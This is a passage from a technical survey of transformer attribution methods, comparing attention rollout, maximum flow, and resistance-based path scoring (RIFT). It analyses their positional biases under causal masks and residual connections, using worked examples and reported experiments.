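That proof is correct but shows very little. If the payoff of a set is the sum of fixed numbers, one per player, each player adds its own number, which is therefore its Shapley value. This is true of any numbers, including random ones. Metzger and colleagues use the same type of payoff. They compute each token's maximum flow separately and define the payoff of a set as the sum of its tokens' flows. They call the resulting link to Shapley values trivial.

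Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also argued that raw attention weights and rollout scores can't be Shapley values. Their proof for attention weights assumes that when a token is absent, its attention passes to the other tokens. They don't apply that rule to flow, which they compute once and hold fixed. If rollout scores also stay fixed, they are Shapley values too.

Rollout is one of the maximum flows. Suppose one unit reaches the output position, and every node receives flow from its sources in proportion to the edge weights. No node handles more than one unit, so no edge carries more than its capacity. The amounts leaving the input tokens then equal the rollout scores, and they add up to 1, the most that can reach the output. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's argument would therefore also make rollout an explanation based on Shapley values, although they exclude it by name.

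Even a correct Shapley value of the total flow would not measure influence, because the payoff is the total flow and not the model's output. If the rows of the matrices sum to one, the total flow to a single output position is 1 for every text, however confident the model is. This contradicts Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's statement that the total flow reflects the model's confidence, though not whether its prediction is right.

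### What could pass and what arrives

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), which traces how individual neurons and attention channels contribute to a prediction, raises a more basic objection to maximum flow. Maximum flow scores a path by its narrowest edge, so it measures how much could be routed to the output rather than how much arrives there.

The flow along a path of 12 edges, each with a weight of 0.5, is 0.5, the same as for a single edge, while multiplying the weights gives about 0.0002. With an attention share of 0.5, every position has such a path to itself through the residual connection, so the last token's flow to its own output can't fall below 0.5, regardless of the number of layers or what the model attends to. More generally, a token's flow can't be smaller than its rollout score, because the part of the rollout that starts from that token is itself a possible flow.

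Oskin also objects that capacities can't be negative, although real contributions can be. Across 18 models, the contributions pushing away from the predicted token had a median total seven times as large as the net contribution of all the components. Taking absolute values would count these contributions as support for the token. Summing products along paths, as rollout does, would still work with negative numbers, and shared edges would not be a problem as long as the contributions were linear. But Oskin points out that removing a component isn't a linear operation, because it changes what the remaining components compute. A sum over paths can therefore describe the original run correctly but poorly predict what would happen without a given token.

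## How the residual share and the causal mask bias scores by position

The fixed attention share of 0.5 that Abnar and Zuidema chose strongly affects which positions score highest in rollout and flow. In decoders, the causal mask does too.

### The same weights with different shares

With an attention share of λ, each layer's matrix is (1 − λ)I + λW. Multiplying the two layers of the three-token example gives

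R = (1 − λ)² I + λ(1 − λ)(W₁ + W₂) + λ² W₂W₁

Here (1 − λ)² I covers information that stays in place in both layers, λ(1 − λ)(W₁ + W₂) covers paths with one attention step, and λ² W₂W₁ covers paths with two. The scores for the last position are therefore:

- Token 1: 0.3λ + 0.19λ²
- Token 2: 1.3λ − 0.83λ²
- Token 3: (1 − 0.8λ)²

| Attention share | Rollout for tokens 1, 2, 3 | Flow for tokens 1, 2, 3 |
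|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49, 0.47, 0.04 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.1975, 0.4425, 0.36 | 0.40, 0.65, 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.0676, 0.2268, 0.7056 | 0.16, 0.26, 0.84 |

Under both methods, each token has the highest score over one range of residual shares. In rollout, token 3 leads for shares below about 0.45, token 2 from there to 0.98, and token 1 only above that. Token 1's lead therefore matters little in practice, but the change of leader between 0.2 and 0.5 is important. Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements for BERT-base suggest a share of about 0.2, at which token 3 would lead by a wide margin.

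A smaller residual share usually moves rollout towards recent tokens. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) proved this for models in which, for any k, a later reader gives the first k tokens no more attention than an earlier reader does. The example meets this condition, and the total rollout score of its first two tokens falls from 0.96 to 0.64 to 0.29 as the share shrinks. Attention matrices averaged over many texts violated the condition in at most 0.42% of comparisons. A single prompt can easily violate it, because one token may attend to its neighbour while the next attends to the start of the text.

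### Why a causal mask favours early tokens

Rollout works like a random walk that starts at the last position in the top layer and goes down one layer at a time. At each step, the walk either stays where it is or moves to another position, and the current position's row gives the probability of each option. A token's rollout score is the probability that the walk ends at that token. Under a causal mask, the walk can only move towards the start of the text, and it can't leave token 1 once it gets there.

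Rollout scores can therefore be unequal even when attention is uniform. Suppose that each position in a two-layer, three-token model divides its attention equally among the tokens it can see. With an attention share of 1, the last position's rollout scores for the first, second and third tokens are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. With a share of 0.5, which includes the residual connection, they are 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44, so the third token now ranks highest and the second ranks lowest.

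The pull towards the start grows with depth. Adding copies of the first layer underneath the original three-token example, with a share of 0.5, has this effect:

| Layers | Rollout for tokens 1, 2, 3 | Flow for tokens 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 | 0.40, 0.65, 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.34, 0.44, 0.22 | 0.75, 0.95, 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.48, 0.39, 0.13 | 1.00, 0.95, 0.60 |

With four layers, both methods rank the tokens from first to last, although the last token still gives 0.7 of its top-layer attention to token 2.

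Jin and colleagues explain the bias by counting paths. In a decoder with L layers, a path from source s to the last position t passes through L − 1 positions in between and can never step back towards the start. The number of such paths is

N(s,t) = C(t − s + L − 1, L − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 28 layers, there are 28 paths from the token just before the last and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back.

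They then prove what each method would give if every edge had the same weight c:

flow = c(t − s + 1)

rollout = cᴸ N(s,t), which grows like (t − s)ᴸ⁻¹

Flow from the input token is at most c(t − s + 1), because t − s + 1 edges lead from it to positions that can still reach the answer. Flow reaches this limit because c can travel to each of those positions in the first layer, stay there until the last layer, and then move to the answer position, without two paths sharing an edge. Flow thus grows linearly with distance from the answer, while rollout grows as a polynomial of degree L − 1. In a 12-layer model, a token 20 positions back would get about 1.9 times the flow and 240 times the rollout of a token 10 positions back, but the best single path would have the same strength for both.

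Real attention weights aren't equal, and each row sums to one, so Jin and colleagues treat this case as a baseline. For real weights, they derive another limit on flow. Everything that starts at token s must enter the answer position through the last layer's edges from positions s to t, so

flow(s) ≤ A_L(t,s) + A_L(t,s+1) + … + A_L(t,t)

In the four-layer example, the limits are 1, 0.95 and 0.60, and the flows reach them exactly. Jin and colleagues found the same in an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. Whenever the flows reach this limit, they rank the tokens from earliest to latest, whatever the model attends to, because each step back through the text adds another positive weight to the sum.

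Across three Qwen3 models, flow ranked the scored tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts. In a Llama model, the correlation between a token's flow score and its closeness to the answer was between −0.67 and −0.55, so earlier tokens tended to score higher. The same correlation for rollout ranged from −0.91 to −0.54 across all the models. The measured effects of replacing tokens had almost no correlation with position (−0.19 to 0.12).

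In one of the tasks, the model had to follow a chain of two facts placed right before the question. Ranking tokens by closeness to the answer gave a correlation of 0.50 with the replacement effects, while flow gave −0.50. There were only 34 such prompts, but they show that the bias can make scores badly misleading when the relevant text comes late.

Depth also matters in real models. When Jin and colleagues computed rollout from only the first two layers of the smaller Qwen3 models, recent tokens tended to score higher, and the correlation between score and recency was 0.59. When they used all 28 layers, the correlation was −0.66, so earlier tokens tended to score higher.

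### Collapse onto the first token

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved where this drift ends if a model has only attention, without residual connections or feed-forward blocks. They assume that the query and key matrices never grow beyond a fixed size, and neither do the products of the value matrices. The softmax then gives every source that the mask allows a weight of at least some ε > 0 in every layer. Under these conditions, the rollout score of token j for any reader i satisfies

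P(i,j) ≤ C(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ for j > 1

where C is a constant below 1 and t is the number of layers after the first. As t grows, the scores of all other tokens shrink to zero and the first token's score approaches 1.

The proof relies on the causal mask, which prevents the walk from moving to a later token. Each position from j onward puts a weight of at least ε on each of the j − 1 tokens before j. The part of the walk that moves to those tokens can't return to j, so each layer multiplies the share that can still reach j by at most 1 − (j − 1)ε. If ε is 0.01, this factor is 0.9 for token 11, and after 32 further layers the token's score is at most 3.4%.

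Other masks change how fast the scores collapse or which tokens they collapse onto. With a sliding window, each token attends only to a fixed number of preceding tokens, but information from the first token can still reach later ones through intermediate tokens. The scores therefore still collapse onto the first token, though more slowly with a narrower window. If all tokens can attend to a prefix of K tokens, and those K tokens can attend to one another, the scores collapse onto the whole prefix, and each prefix token keeps a positive share.

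Wu and colleagues connect these results to attention sinks, which tend to appear on the same tokens. But the theorem is about products of attention weights across layers, not the weights in any one layer. When attention is even, no token stands out as a sink in a single row of a long text's attention matrix, yet the product still collapses onto the first token. The theorem alone therefore doesn't explain why trained models give that token so much attention.

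Many models counteract the pull towards the start by making attention decline with distance. ALiBi, one way of telling a model where tokens are, subtracts a penalty of m from the attention score for each position between reader and source. The jumps along a path always add up to the total distance x, so every path from the same token gets the same total penalty. The rollout score then depends on the number of paths and the penalty, up to constant factors:

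P ∝ C(t + x, x) e⁻ᵐˣ

This expression is largest near x = t/(eᵐ − 1). In a 12-layer model, where t is 11, the peak is about 9 tokens back for m = 0.8 and about 105 tokens back for m = 0.1. Adding layers moves the peak further back. Most current models use RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. Wu and colleagues find a similar trade-off with RoPE, but a much weaker decline.

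They also trained small attention-only networks to retrieve a label from a list of eight pairs, with the right pair equally likely to be anywhere in the list. Deeper networks favoured answers near the start more strongly, with or without position encodings. ALiBi reduced this preference more than RoPE did. The test measured the networks' accuracy, not their attention weights, so some of the bias towards early tokens must be real. A score isn't wrong just because it favours early tokens, though it may greatly exaggerate how much they matter.

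### What the residual connection changes

Large language models don't depend only on their first token. They often use information at the beginning and end of a long prompt better than information in between, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". Wu and colleagues' theorem doesn't predict the advantage at the end, because it leaves out residual connections. Herasimchyk and colleagues put them back by giving each layer t its own attention share λₜ. Under assumptions like those of Wu and colleagues, the outcome depends on the sum of the shares:

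- If λ₁ + λ₂ + … is finite, every token keeps a positive part of its own rollout score, however many layers there are.
- If the sum is infinite, all scores collapse onto the first token.

A residual connection therefore doesn't prevent collapse by itself. With a fixed share of 0.5 or 0.01, the sum over the layers grows without limit, though more slowly for 0.01. With shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the sum is 1, and the last token's score for its own position never falls below about 0.29.

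The result also depends on the assumption that attention weights stay above ε. In a two-token model with an attention share of 1 in every layer, the second token might give the first a weight of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on in successive layers. The attention shares then add up to infinity, but the second token still keeps about 58% of its own score.

No real model has infinitely many layers, so the theorem can't say whether a given one has collapsed. Its bound is more useful, because it limits the score of token j to at most

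exp(−(j − 1)ε(λ₁ + … + λ_T))

after T layers. The limit depends on the total share and not directly on the number of layers. Twelve layers with a share of 0.5 have a total of 6, while twelve with a share of 0.2 have a total of only 2.4.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives exact rollout scores for a simpler model, in which every token spreads its attention evenly and the share λ is the same in all layers. In long texts, the scores decline smoothly from the first token, then jump at the last. The jump equals (1 − λ)ᴸ, the part of the last token that bypasses attention in all L layers. With 24 layers, this is about 0.08 for a share of 0.1, but only 0.00000006 for a share of 0.5. In a text of 2,048 tokens, the jump is larger than the score each token would get from an even split only if the share is below about 0.27.

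In this model, an attention share of 0.5 implies that attention does not scale the vectors it mixes before adding them to the residual. If it multiplies them by a gain g, the layer is I + gM, where M is the matrix of even attention weights. Rescaling the layer's rows to sum to one gives attention a share of λ = g/(1 + g), which is 0.5 when g = 1 and 0.2 when g = 0.25.

Chowdhury compared the formula with an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, whose random weights make its attention almost even. Chowdhury used gradients to measure how sensitive the last position was to each token, and the formula's scores had a rank correlation of 0.99 with these measurements. Removing RoPE made almost no difference. The bias towards both ends can therefore exist before training.

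Chowdhury argues that ordinary training doesn't overcome this bias. In a trained copy of the model, the ratio between the highest and lowest sensitivity was about 1,000, compared with 100 before training. The evidence comes from gradients in one small model, and Chowdhury doesn't claim that they directly measure how well it retrieves information. The trained model also had sharp peaks in sensitivity where one document ended and another began, which a formula based only on position couldn't have predicted.

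### Measuring the share in each layer

Instead of choosing a share, one can estimate it from the vectors in each layer. Let X(t−1) be the vectors entering a layer, Attn the update from attention, and X(t) their sum. Herasimchyk and colleagues use

λₜ = (‖X(t)‖ + ‖Attn‖ − ‖X(t−1)‖) / (2‖X(t)‖)

where the norms cover all tokens and all dimensions. This is a Shapley value with two players, the residual vectors and the attention update, and the length of their sum as the payoff. Attention contributes ‖Attn‖ if it joins first and ‖X(t)‖ − ‖X(t−1)‖ if it joins second. The formula averages the two and divides by the total.

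Suppose the residual has length 10 and the attention update has length 3. The share is 0.23 if the two vectors point the same way, 0.16 if they are perpendicular, and 0 if they point in opposite directions. A simpler formula that divides the update's length by the sum of both lengths gives 0.23 in all three cases.

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested three choices of share in 30 settings, pairing each of ten models (3 to 176 billion parameters) with each of three collections of texts. For each setting, they averaged the influence of the token at each position over many prompts and compared the resulting profile with rollout's prediction. They measured influence mainly by the gradient of the predicted token's probability. As a check, they set each token's vector to zero and measured the change in the predicted token's score.

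To compare two profiles, they used the average distance that scores would have to move to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. The results were as follows, with the lowest distance being best:

| Test | Attention only (λ = 1) | Fixed half (λ = 0.5) | Measured shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, 256 tokens, 30 settings | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Zeroed vectors, 256 tokens, 10 models | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
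| Gradients, 2,048 tokens, 10 models | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.10 |

In a text of 256 tokens, a distance of 0.60 means moving the scores by about 150 positions on average, compared with about 23 for a distance of 0.09. Using a fixed share of 0.5 was hardly any better than leaving out the residual connection. These models have between 28 and 80 layers, so even a share of 0.5 per layer adds up to at least 14. On the longer texts, the fixed share was close to the measured shares in two of the ALiBi models but far from them in all the RoPE models.

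The share also depends on how it is measured, so measuring it does not give a single correct value. On one text collection, the average distance was 0.24 with the simpler formula and 0.10 with the Shapley version. The simpler formula did worse for all five RoPE models but better for three of the five ALiBi models.

Herasimchyk and colleagues also changed the residual share in six models by multiplying every attention update by 0.8 or 1.2. Rollout correctly predicted whether the first and last 26 positions would gain or lose influence in all 24 comparisons, though four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. These results are good evidence that the balance between attention and the residual connection affects position bias. However, rollout usually overstated the size of the changes. In one model, it predicted that weakening attention would raise the influence of the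 last positions by 8.9 percentage points, but the measured increase was 1.6.

All these results concern average profiles by position, so they don't show which word mattered in any one prompt. For the ALiBi models, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed the words' contribution to the attention weights and kept only the mask and the distance penalties. Rollout then gives the same attention matrices for every text, yet it matched the average profile closely. A method can therefore do very well on this test even if it can't distinguish "dull" from "film" at the same position.

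The matrices for the RoPE models included information from the texts, but as averages. Herasimchyk and colleagues built them with a score like ALTI's, which takes value vectors into account, rather than with plain attention weights. It is still unknown whether measured shares would improve ordinary rollout's ranking of the words in a prompt. A single share per layer also leaves out differences between tokens, which were large in Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements on BERT.

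### Dividing by position

Abnar and Zuidema expected both of their methods to favour initial tokens in decoders. They suggested first normalising by the receptive field of attention, the set of tokens that a position can read from, but gave no formula. The general idea is to divide each token's score by the score it would get from its position alone.

Metzger and colleagues turned this into a definite requirement for flow. If every edge has the same capacity c, the normalised flow should be c for every token. To predict the token at position n, the flow has to reach position n − 1. By Jin and colleagues' result, the flow from token m is then c(n − m), so the right divisor is n − m. The divisor that Metzger and colleagues print is

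1 + (O − (n − m)) − m

where O is the number of tokens in the decoder. The m cancels, leaving 1 + O − n, which is the same for every source token. With four tokens of context, a fifth to predict and O = 5, the flows in the equal-capacity case are 4c, 3c, 2c and c, and the printed divisor is 1 for all of them. It therefore can't meet their own requirement or change any ranking.

Their account of the bias also gets its direction wrong. They say the correction is needed because later tokens have more incoming edges, so flow favours them. But flow leaves an input token through its outgoing edges, and early tokens have more of those. In their experiments with GPT-2 and DialoGPT, a conversational model, the first token contributed most whatever the input was. The causal mask could produce such a bias regardless of the training data, though they suggest that DialoGPT's training on short Reddit messages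 made the bias useful.

Correcting the divisor doesn't solve the problem, because real attention rows sum to one. In the four-layer example, dividing the flows of 1, 0.95 and 0.60 by 3, 2 and 1 gives 0.33, 0.48 and 0.60, which reverses the ranking from earliest-first to latest-first. More generally, when the residual share is fixed at one half, flows that reach Jin and colleagues' limit all lie between 0.5 and 1, so a token more than twice as far from the predicted position as another always gets the lower score.

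Subtracting works better than dividing here, but once all flows reach the limit, it recovers only the last layer's edge weights. The difference between the limits for two neighbouring tokens is the last layer's edge weight for the earlier one. In the example, the differences are 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 and 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. Together with the remaining 0.60, they are exactly the last layer's row. The flows then carry no information from the lower layers, and no correction for position can recover it.

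Rollout loses less. A natural divisor is the score that each position would get if attention were even, with the same number of layers and the same share. Chowdhury's formula supplies this baseline. For the original two-layer example, it gives:

| Attention share | Rollout | Rollout with even attention | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49, 0.47, 0.04 | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | 0.80, 1.69, 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 | 0.32, 0.24, 0.44 | 0.62, 1.87, 0.81 |
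| 0.2 | 0.07, 0.23, 0.71 | 0.13, 0.12, 0.75 | 0.52, 1.93, 0.94 |

Token 2 now ranks first with every share, as expected from its large attention weights. The choice of share still affects the order of tokens 1 and 3. Jin and colleagues got poor results for rollout, but they tested only uncorrected scores, so a corrected version might do better.

Division can remove a positional bias shared by all prompts of the same length. It is unlikely to change which of two neighbouring words in the middle of a long prompt scores higher, because their divisors are almost equal. If rollout ranks "film" above "dull" because it leaves out the value vectors, that ranking will normally remain after the correction.

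Dividing by position can also hide part of a model's real reliance on the start of a prompt, such as Wu and colleagues found in their deeper networks. The corrected score measures whether a token scored higher than is usual for its position, rather than how much it influenced the output.

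## Scoring a token by its strongest path

Rollout and flow both add up the paths from a token to the answer, so many weak paths can outweigh one strong path. Early tokens have the most paths under a causal mask. One can score each token by its strongest path alone instead of correcting the totals for position afterwards. Jin and colleagues do this with RIFT (Resistance-based Information Flow in Transformers), which treats the attention graph as an electrical network.

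### The path of least resistance

RIFT uses the same graph as rollout and flow, with averaged heads and an attention share of 0.5. Each edge acts as a wire whose resistance is one divided by its weight. An edge with a weight of 0.5 has a resistance of 2, and one with a weight of 0.01 has a resistance of 100. Resistances along a path add up, and a token's score is one divided by the smallest total:

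R(P) = Σ 1/A(e), summed over the edges e of path P

RIFT(s) = 1 / min R(P), over all paths P from token s to the answer position

The answer position is the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. Dynamic programming finds the smallest total without listing the paths. Let B_l(i) be the smallest resistance from position i, after layer l, to the answer position after the last layer. At the top, B is zero for the answer position and infinite for all others. The values one layer down are

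B_{l−1}(j) = min [1/A_l(i,j) + B_l(i)], over all readers i from j onward

This works because every path from j starts with an edge to some token i in the next layer, and the strongest way to continue is the strongest path from i. One pass from the last layer to the first scores all the tokens. As with rollout, the computation grows with the number of layers times the square of the number of tokens.

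In the three-token example, the last layer's edges into position 3 have weights of 0.05, 0.35 and 0.6, so their resistances are 20, 2.86 and 1.67. Adding the first layer gives:

- Token 1: the smallest of 1 + 20, 4 + 2.86 and 10 + 1.67, which is 6.86
- Token 2: the smaller of 1.33 + 2.86 and 3.33 + 1.67, which is 4.19
- Token 3: 1.67 + 1.67 = 3.33

The scores are about 0.146, 0.239 and 0.300. Token 3 ranks first, although position 3 gives it only 0.2 of its attention in each layer, because the residual connection provides a path with no weak edge. This result depends on the attention share, as in rollout. With a share of 1, tokens 1 and 2 tie at 0.29 and token 3 scores 0.10.

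If all edges had the same weight, every token would get the same RIFT score, regardless of position. With real weights, some positional bias can remain. The first token can attend only to itself, so staying in place adds exactly 1 to its path length per layer, compared with up to 2 for other tokens. In the four-layer version of the example, rollout and flow rank the first token highest and the last lowest, while RIFT reverses that order (0.113, 0.146 and 0.150). With twelve layers, the RIFT scores are 0.059, 0.057 and 0.050, so the first token leads. These differences are still small compared with those in rollout, which would give token 3 only about 0.002.

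### Other ways to score one path

The widest path is the path whose weakest edge has the largest weight. The same dynamic program finds it, using the minimum of the weights instead of the sum of the resistances. The multiplicative path has the largest product of edge weights, and that product is the largest single term in rollout's sum. A simpler score ignores paths and takes the largest attention weight from the answer position to the token across all layers.

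| Score for the last position | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIFT | 0.146 | 0.239 | 0.300 |
| Widest path | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Multiplicative path | 0.0875 | 0.2625 | 0.36 |
| Largest attention weight | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The path scores differ in how much they penalise a weak edge. A path with weights 0.01 and 1 has the same product as a path with weights 0.1 and 0.1, but its resistance is 101 instead of 20, so RIFT scores it much lower. The widest-path score is also lower for the first path, but it depends only on the weakest edge. It is therefore the same for weights of 0.1 and 1 as for 0.1 and 0.1, while RIFT scores the former higher because its resistance is 11 instead of 20.

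Treviño Gavito, Klabjan and Utke (2023) used the multiplicative path before RIFT, in *Multi-Layer Attention-Based Explainability via Transformers for Tabular Data*. Their transformers read tables and treat groups of related columns as tokens. They gave each edge a length of −log a, where a is its attention weight, so that the shortest path has the largest product of weights, and found that path with Dijkstra's algorithm. To avoid averaging heads, they trained a model with one head per layer to imitate a model with several, and explained the single-head model.

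They compared their explanations with those of other methods, not with the effects of changing the input. On average, their two highest-ranked groups of columns included at least one of another method's top two in more than 75% of cases. But the forest dataset had only five groups and the network-intrusion dataset four, so two pairs chosen at random would overlap in 70% and 83% of cases, respectively. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the path identifies the columns the model used.

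RIFT's best path often has a simple form. The information stays at the source's position for some layers, jumps to the answer position in layer l, and stays there. With a for the head-averaged attention weight, s for the source and t for the answer position, the resistance of such a path is

Σ_{k<l} 2/(1 + a_k(s,s)) + 2/a_l(t,s) + Σ_{k>l} 2/(1 + a_k(t,t))

A step that stays at the same position adds between 1 and 2 to a path's total, while a jump to another position with an attention weight of 0.05 adds 40. In a 28-layer model, a path with one such jump has 27 other steps, which together add between 27 and 54, so they can matter as much as the jump. Scoring a token by its largest attention weight ignores these steps.

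### Predicting the effect of replacing a token

Jin and colleagues originally expected effective resistance, another electrical measure, to work. It lets current spread over all paths, so extra paths always lower the resistance. In exploratory tests on 192 prompts for each of two models, it varied mostly with token position, while the path of least resistance predicted influence much better. They then fixed the code, the sample sizes and a decision rule before measuring any effects on new prompts. The rule required RIFT to beat rollout, flow and closeness to the answer in every new dataset, with a 95% confidence interval for each difference entirely above zero.

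The experiments used three Qwen3 models, two with 1.7 billion parameters and one with 4 billion, and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. The 576 new prompts formed nine sets of 64. Seven sets contained synthetic lookup tasks with a single letter as the answer. In single-hop lookup, each record pairs a key with a letter, as in "river: M", and the model must find the letter for one key. In two-hop lookup, the key leads to a word, which leads to the letter. In first-value recall, each key appears twice with different letters, and the model must return the earlier one. The other two sets contained questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Each answer was one word that the model could copy from the text.

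They scored 12 tokens in each prompt. For the synthetic tasks, these came from the records that led to the answer, from other records and from filler text. They measured a token's influence as the average absolute change in the model's output over the token's two random replacements. For the synthetic tasks, this was the change in the model's preference for the right letter over a letter absent from the records. For SQuAD, it was the change in the log-probability of the answer.

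| Task | Prompts | RIFT | Rollout | Flow | Closeness to answer | Agreement of two replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop lookup | 283 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.11 | 0.62 |
| Two-hop lookup | 34 | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| First-value recall | 131 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| SQuAD | 128 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 | −0.15 | 0.65 |

RIFT's average rank correlation with measured influence ranged from 0.52 to 0.68 across datasets. This was higher than the correlation for rollout by 0.23 to 0.50, for flow by 0.44 to 0.65, and for closeness to the answer by 0.41 to 0.88. RIFT met the decision rule in all 27 comparisons, but for the Qwen3 models the comparisons with flow and with closeness are nearly the same test, because flow ranked tokens almost exactly by position.

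The agreement column compares two single replacements, while RIFT's scores in the table are correlations with the average of both, which is less noisy. When compared fairly, with one replacement at a time, RIFT reached 0.48 to 0.63, or 77% to 96% of the agreement between two replacements. This is impressive for a method that never changes the input, but that agreement is itself low because single replacements are noisy. By a rough estimate, a perfect score could reach a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the average of two replacements, well above RIFT's scores in the table.

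RIFT is also quick to compute. On the SQuAD prompts, it scored all the tokens in a median of 1.3 milliseconds on one processor thread, while replacing each token in turn took several seconds on a graphics processor. But RIFT needs the attention weights of every layer, which the fast attention code in common use doesn't return. Storing them would be a serious problem for long prompts, because even after averaging the heads, a 28-layer model has about 140 billion nonzero weights for a text of 100,000 tokens.

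### How much the choice of path matters

Jin and colleagues also compared RIFT with the other scores on the same prompts. The widest path tied with RIFT in four of the nine datasets and was 0.04 to 0.06 behind in the others. The multiplicative path was clearly behind in seven datasets, by 0.04 to 0.10, and the largest attention weight was clearly behind in eight, by 0.05 to 0.20. Because Jin and colleagues chose these comparisons after the main results, the small differences deserve less confidence than RIFT's large leads over rollout and flow.

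Even the largest attention weight had a higher average correlation than rollout on all nine datasets, so most of the improvement comes from not adding up paths. Using resistance to choose among them contributes much less.

In 94% to 100% of prompts, the best path from the token holding the answer made a single jump to the answer position. In 87% of the Qwen3 prompts on the synthetic tasks, this jump was in layer 20 of 28 in the smaller models and layer 25 of 36 in the larger one. The model might retrieve the answer in that layer, but Jin and colleagues didn't test this by intervening there. The scoring rule also favours single jumps. Two jumps with attention weights of 0.3 have a total resistance of 13.3, while one jump with a weight of 0.2 and one step in place have at most 12.

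They hypothesize that RIFT succeeds because content travels through a few strong paths, while the many weak paths mostly reflect position. This is plausible for tasks that involve copying a word or a letter, because the answer position can read it directly. Methods that add up paths could do better on tasks where a token's information reaches the answer through many positions.

### What the correlations leave open

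Much of RIFT's correlation in the synthetic tasks comes from separating relevant records from irrelevant ones. A score that only marked the tokens of the relevant records would reach 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's 0.52 to 0.63. Among the remaining tokens, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33, though agreement between two replacements was also low, at 0.29 to 0.43. Relevant tokens also made up a much larger share of the 12 scored tokens than of the prompts, which increases the effect of this separation on the correlation.

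The SQuAD results are stronger evidence that RIFT does more than find the answer. RIFT ranked the answer word first in 55 of 64 prompts for Qwen3 and 60 of 64 for Llama, while none of the three main rival methods did so in more than 13. A baseline that marked only the answer word and any words in its sentence that also appeared in the question had correlations of 0.61 and 0.60, below RIFT's 0.68 and 0.67. Among the unmarked words, RIFT's correlations were still 0.44 and 0.42, about the same as the agreement between two replacements.

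The 576 prompts, 448 of them synthetic, had at most 307 tokens each, and every answer was a single token. The SQuAD prompts included only questions that the models answered correctly. The results therefore don't show how well RIFT works on long documents, written-out reasoning or mistakes. They also show little about attention sinks at the start of a prompt, because the scored tokens were ordinary words from the records, paragraphs and filler. RIFT could rank these sinks highly because they receive so much attention.

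Jin and colleagues compared RIFT only with uncorrected rollout and flow, so rollout corrected for position could be a stronger baseline. Like rollout, RIFT can't distinguish tokens that support the answer from tokens that oppose it, and its correlation with the signed effects of replacement was lower, at 0.29 to 0.47.

### Keeping all the important edges

A method can also keep several strong paths for each prediction. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) start from the final vector at the answer position and examine the terms that were summed to produce it. They keep the terms whose contributions are above a threshold, move down to the vectors those terms came from, and repeat until they reach the input. This gives a small graph of the tokens, attention heads and feed-forward blocks that contributed most.

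The method measures an edge's importance with the distance score from ALTI, which compares each added vector with the total. The edges therefore account for value vectors, the residual connection and the output of the feed-forward blocks. Each head has its own edges. The method needs one run of the model.

The threshold applies to each edge separately, which can mislead in two ways. With a threshold of 0.04, the method keeps a path of ten edges that each have an importance of 0.05, although the product of their weights is about 10⁻¹³. And if a vector receives 0.03 from each of 30 sources, the method drops all of them, even though together they account for 90% of it.

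Ferrando and Voita compared their graphs with results from activation patching, in which researchers replace a component's output with its output on a contrasting prompt and measure the effect. One task for GPT-2 was to complete a sentence with whichever of two names hadn't been repeated. The graphs contained most of the heads that patching had found, along with others that were active in nearly every prompt. Those general heads disappeared when they subtracted the results for contrasting prompts. Their method took 5 seconds for 50 examples, while an automated patching method took 8 minutes.

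Removing everything outside the graph is a stronger test than checking agreement with known heads. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) kept the edges that each method scored highest, replaced the values of the others with those from a contrasting prompt, and measured how closely the model's preference between two answers matched the original. On their scale, where 0 is best, information flow routes scored 0.22 to 0.83 across 11 combinations of model and task. Random edges scored 0.68 to 0.75 and did better than the routes in three combinations. A gradient-based approximation of patching scored 0.00 to 0.22 and did better than the routes in all 11. The test puts the routes at a disadvantage, however, because keeping edges that matter equally in both prompts does not improve the score.

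Other researchers have turned the routes into token scores by passing importance back through the edges to the input. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, tested such scores by setting GPT-2's input vectors to zero one after another, starting with either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring tokens. The area between the two probability curves was 0.084 for information flow routes, about the same as for their own method (0.085), and −0.001 for a random ranking. But the route scores don't depend on the predicted word. One name received 7.2% of the total whether the output to explain was that name or a different one.

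In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested longer prompts and measured what share of the tokens known to be relevant appeared in the top 10% of each ranking. In one test with Qwen3 8B, the routes recovered 57.5% of these tokens, while masking one sentence at a time recovered 25.5%. In another test, the routes recovered only 1.2%. Explaining a 5,000-token output with the routes took more than 38 minutes because the method handles each output token separately.

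These token scores add up paths, as rollout does, but use more informative edge weights. RIFT keeps rollout's simple weights and follows a single path. Replacing those weights with ones based on value-vector lengths hardly changed RIFT's results on the synthetic tasks and slightly lowered them on SQuAD. Jin and colleagues didn't include information flow routes in their comparison, so it is unclear how much of rollout's poor performance comes from adding up paths and how much from its weights.

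## Weighting heads by gradients or by learned coefficients

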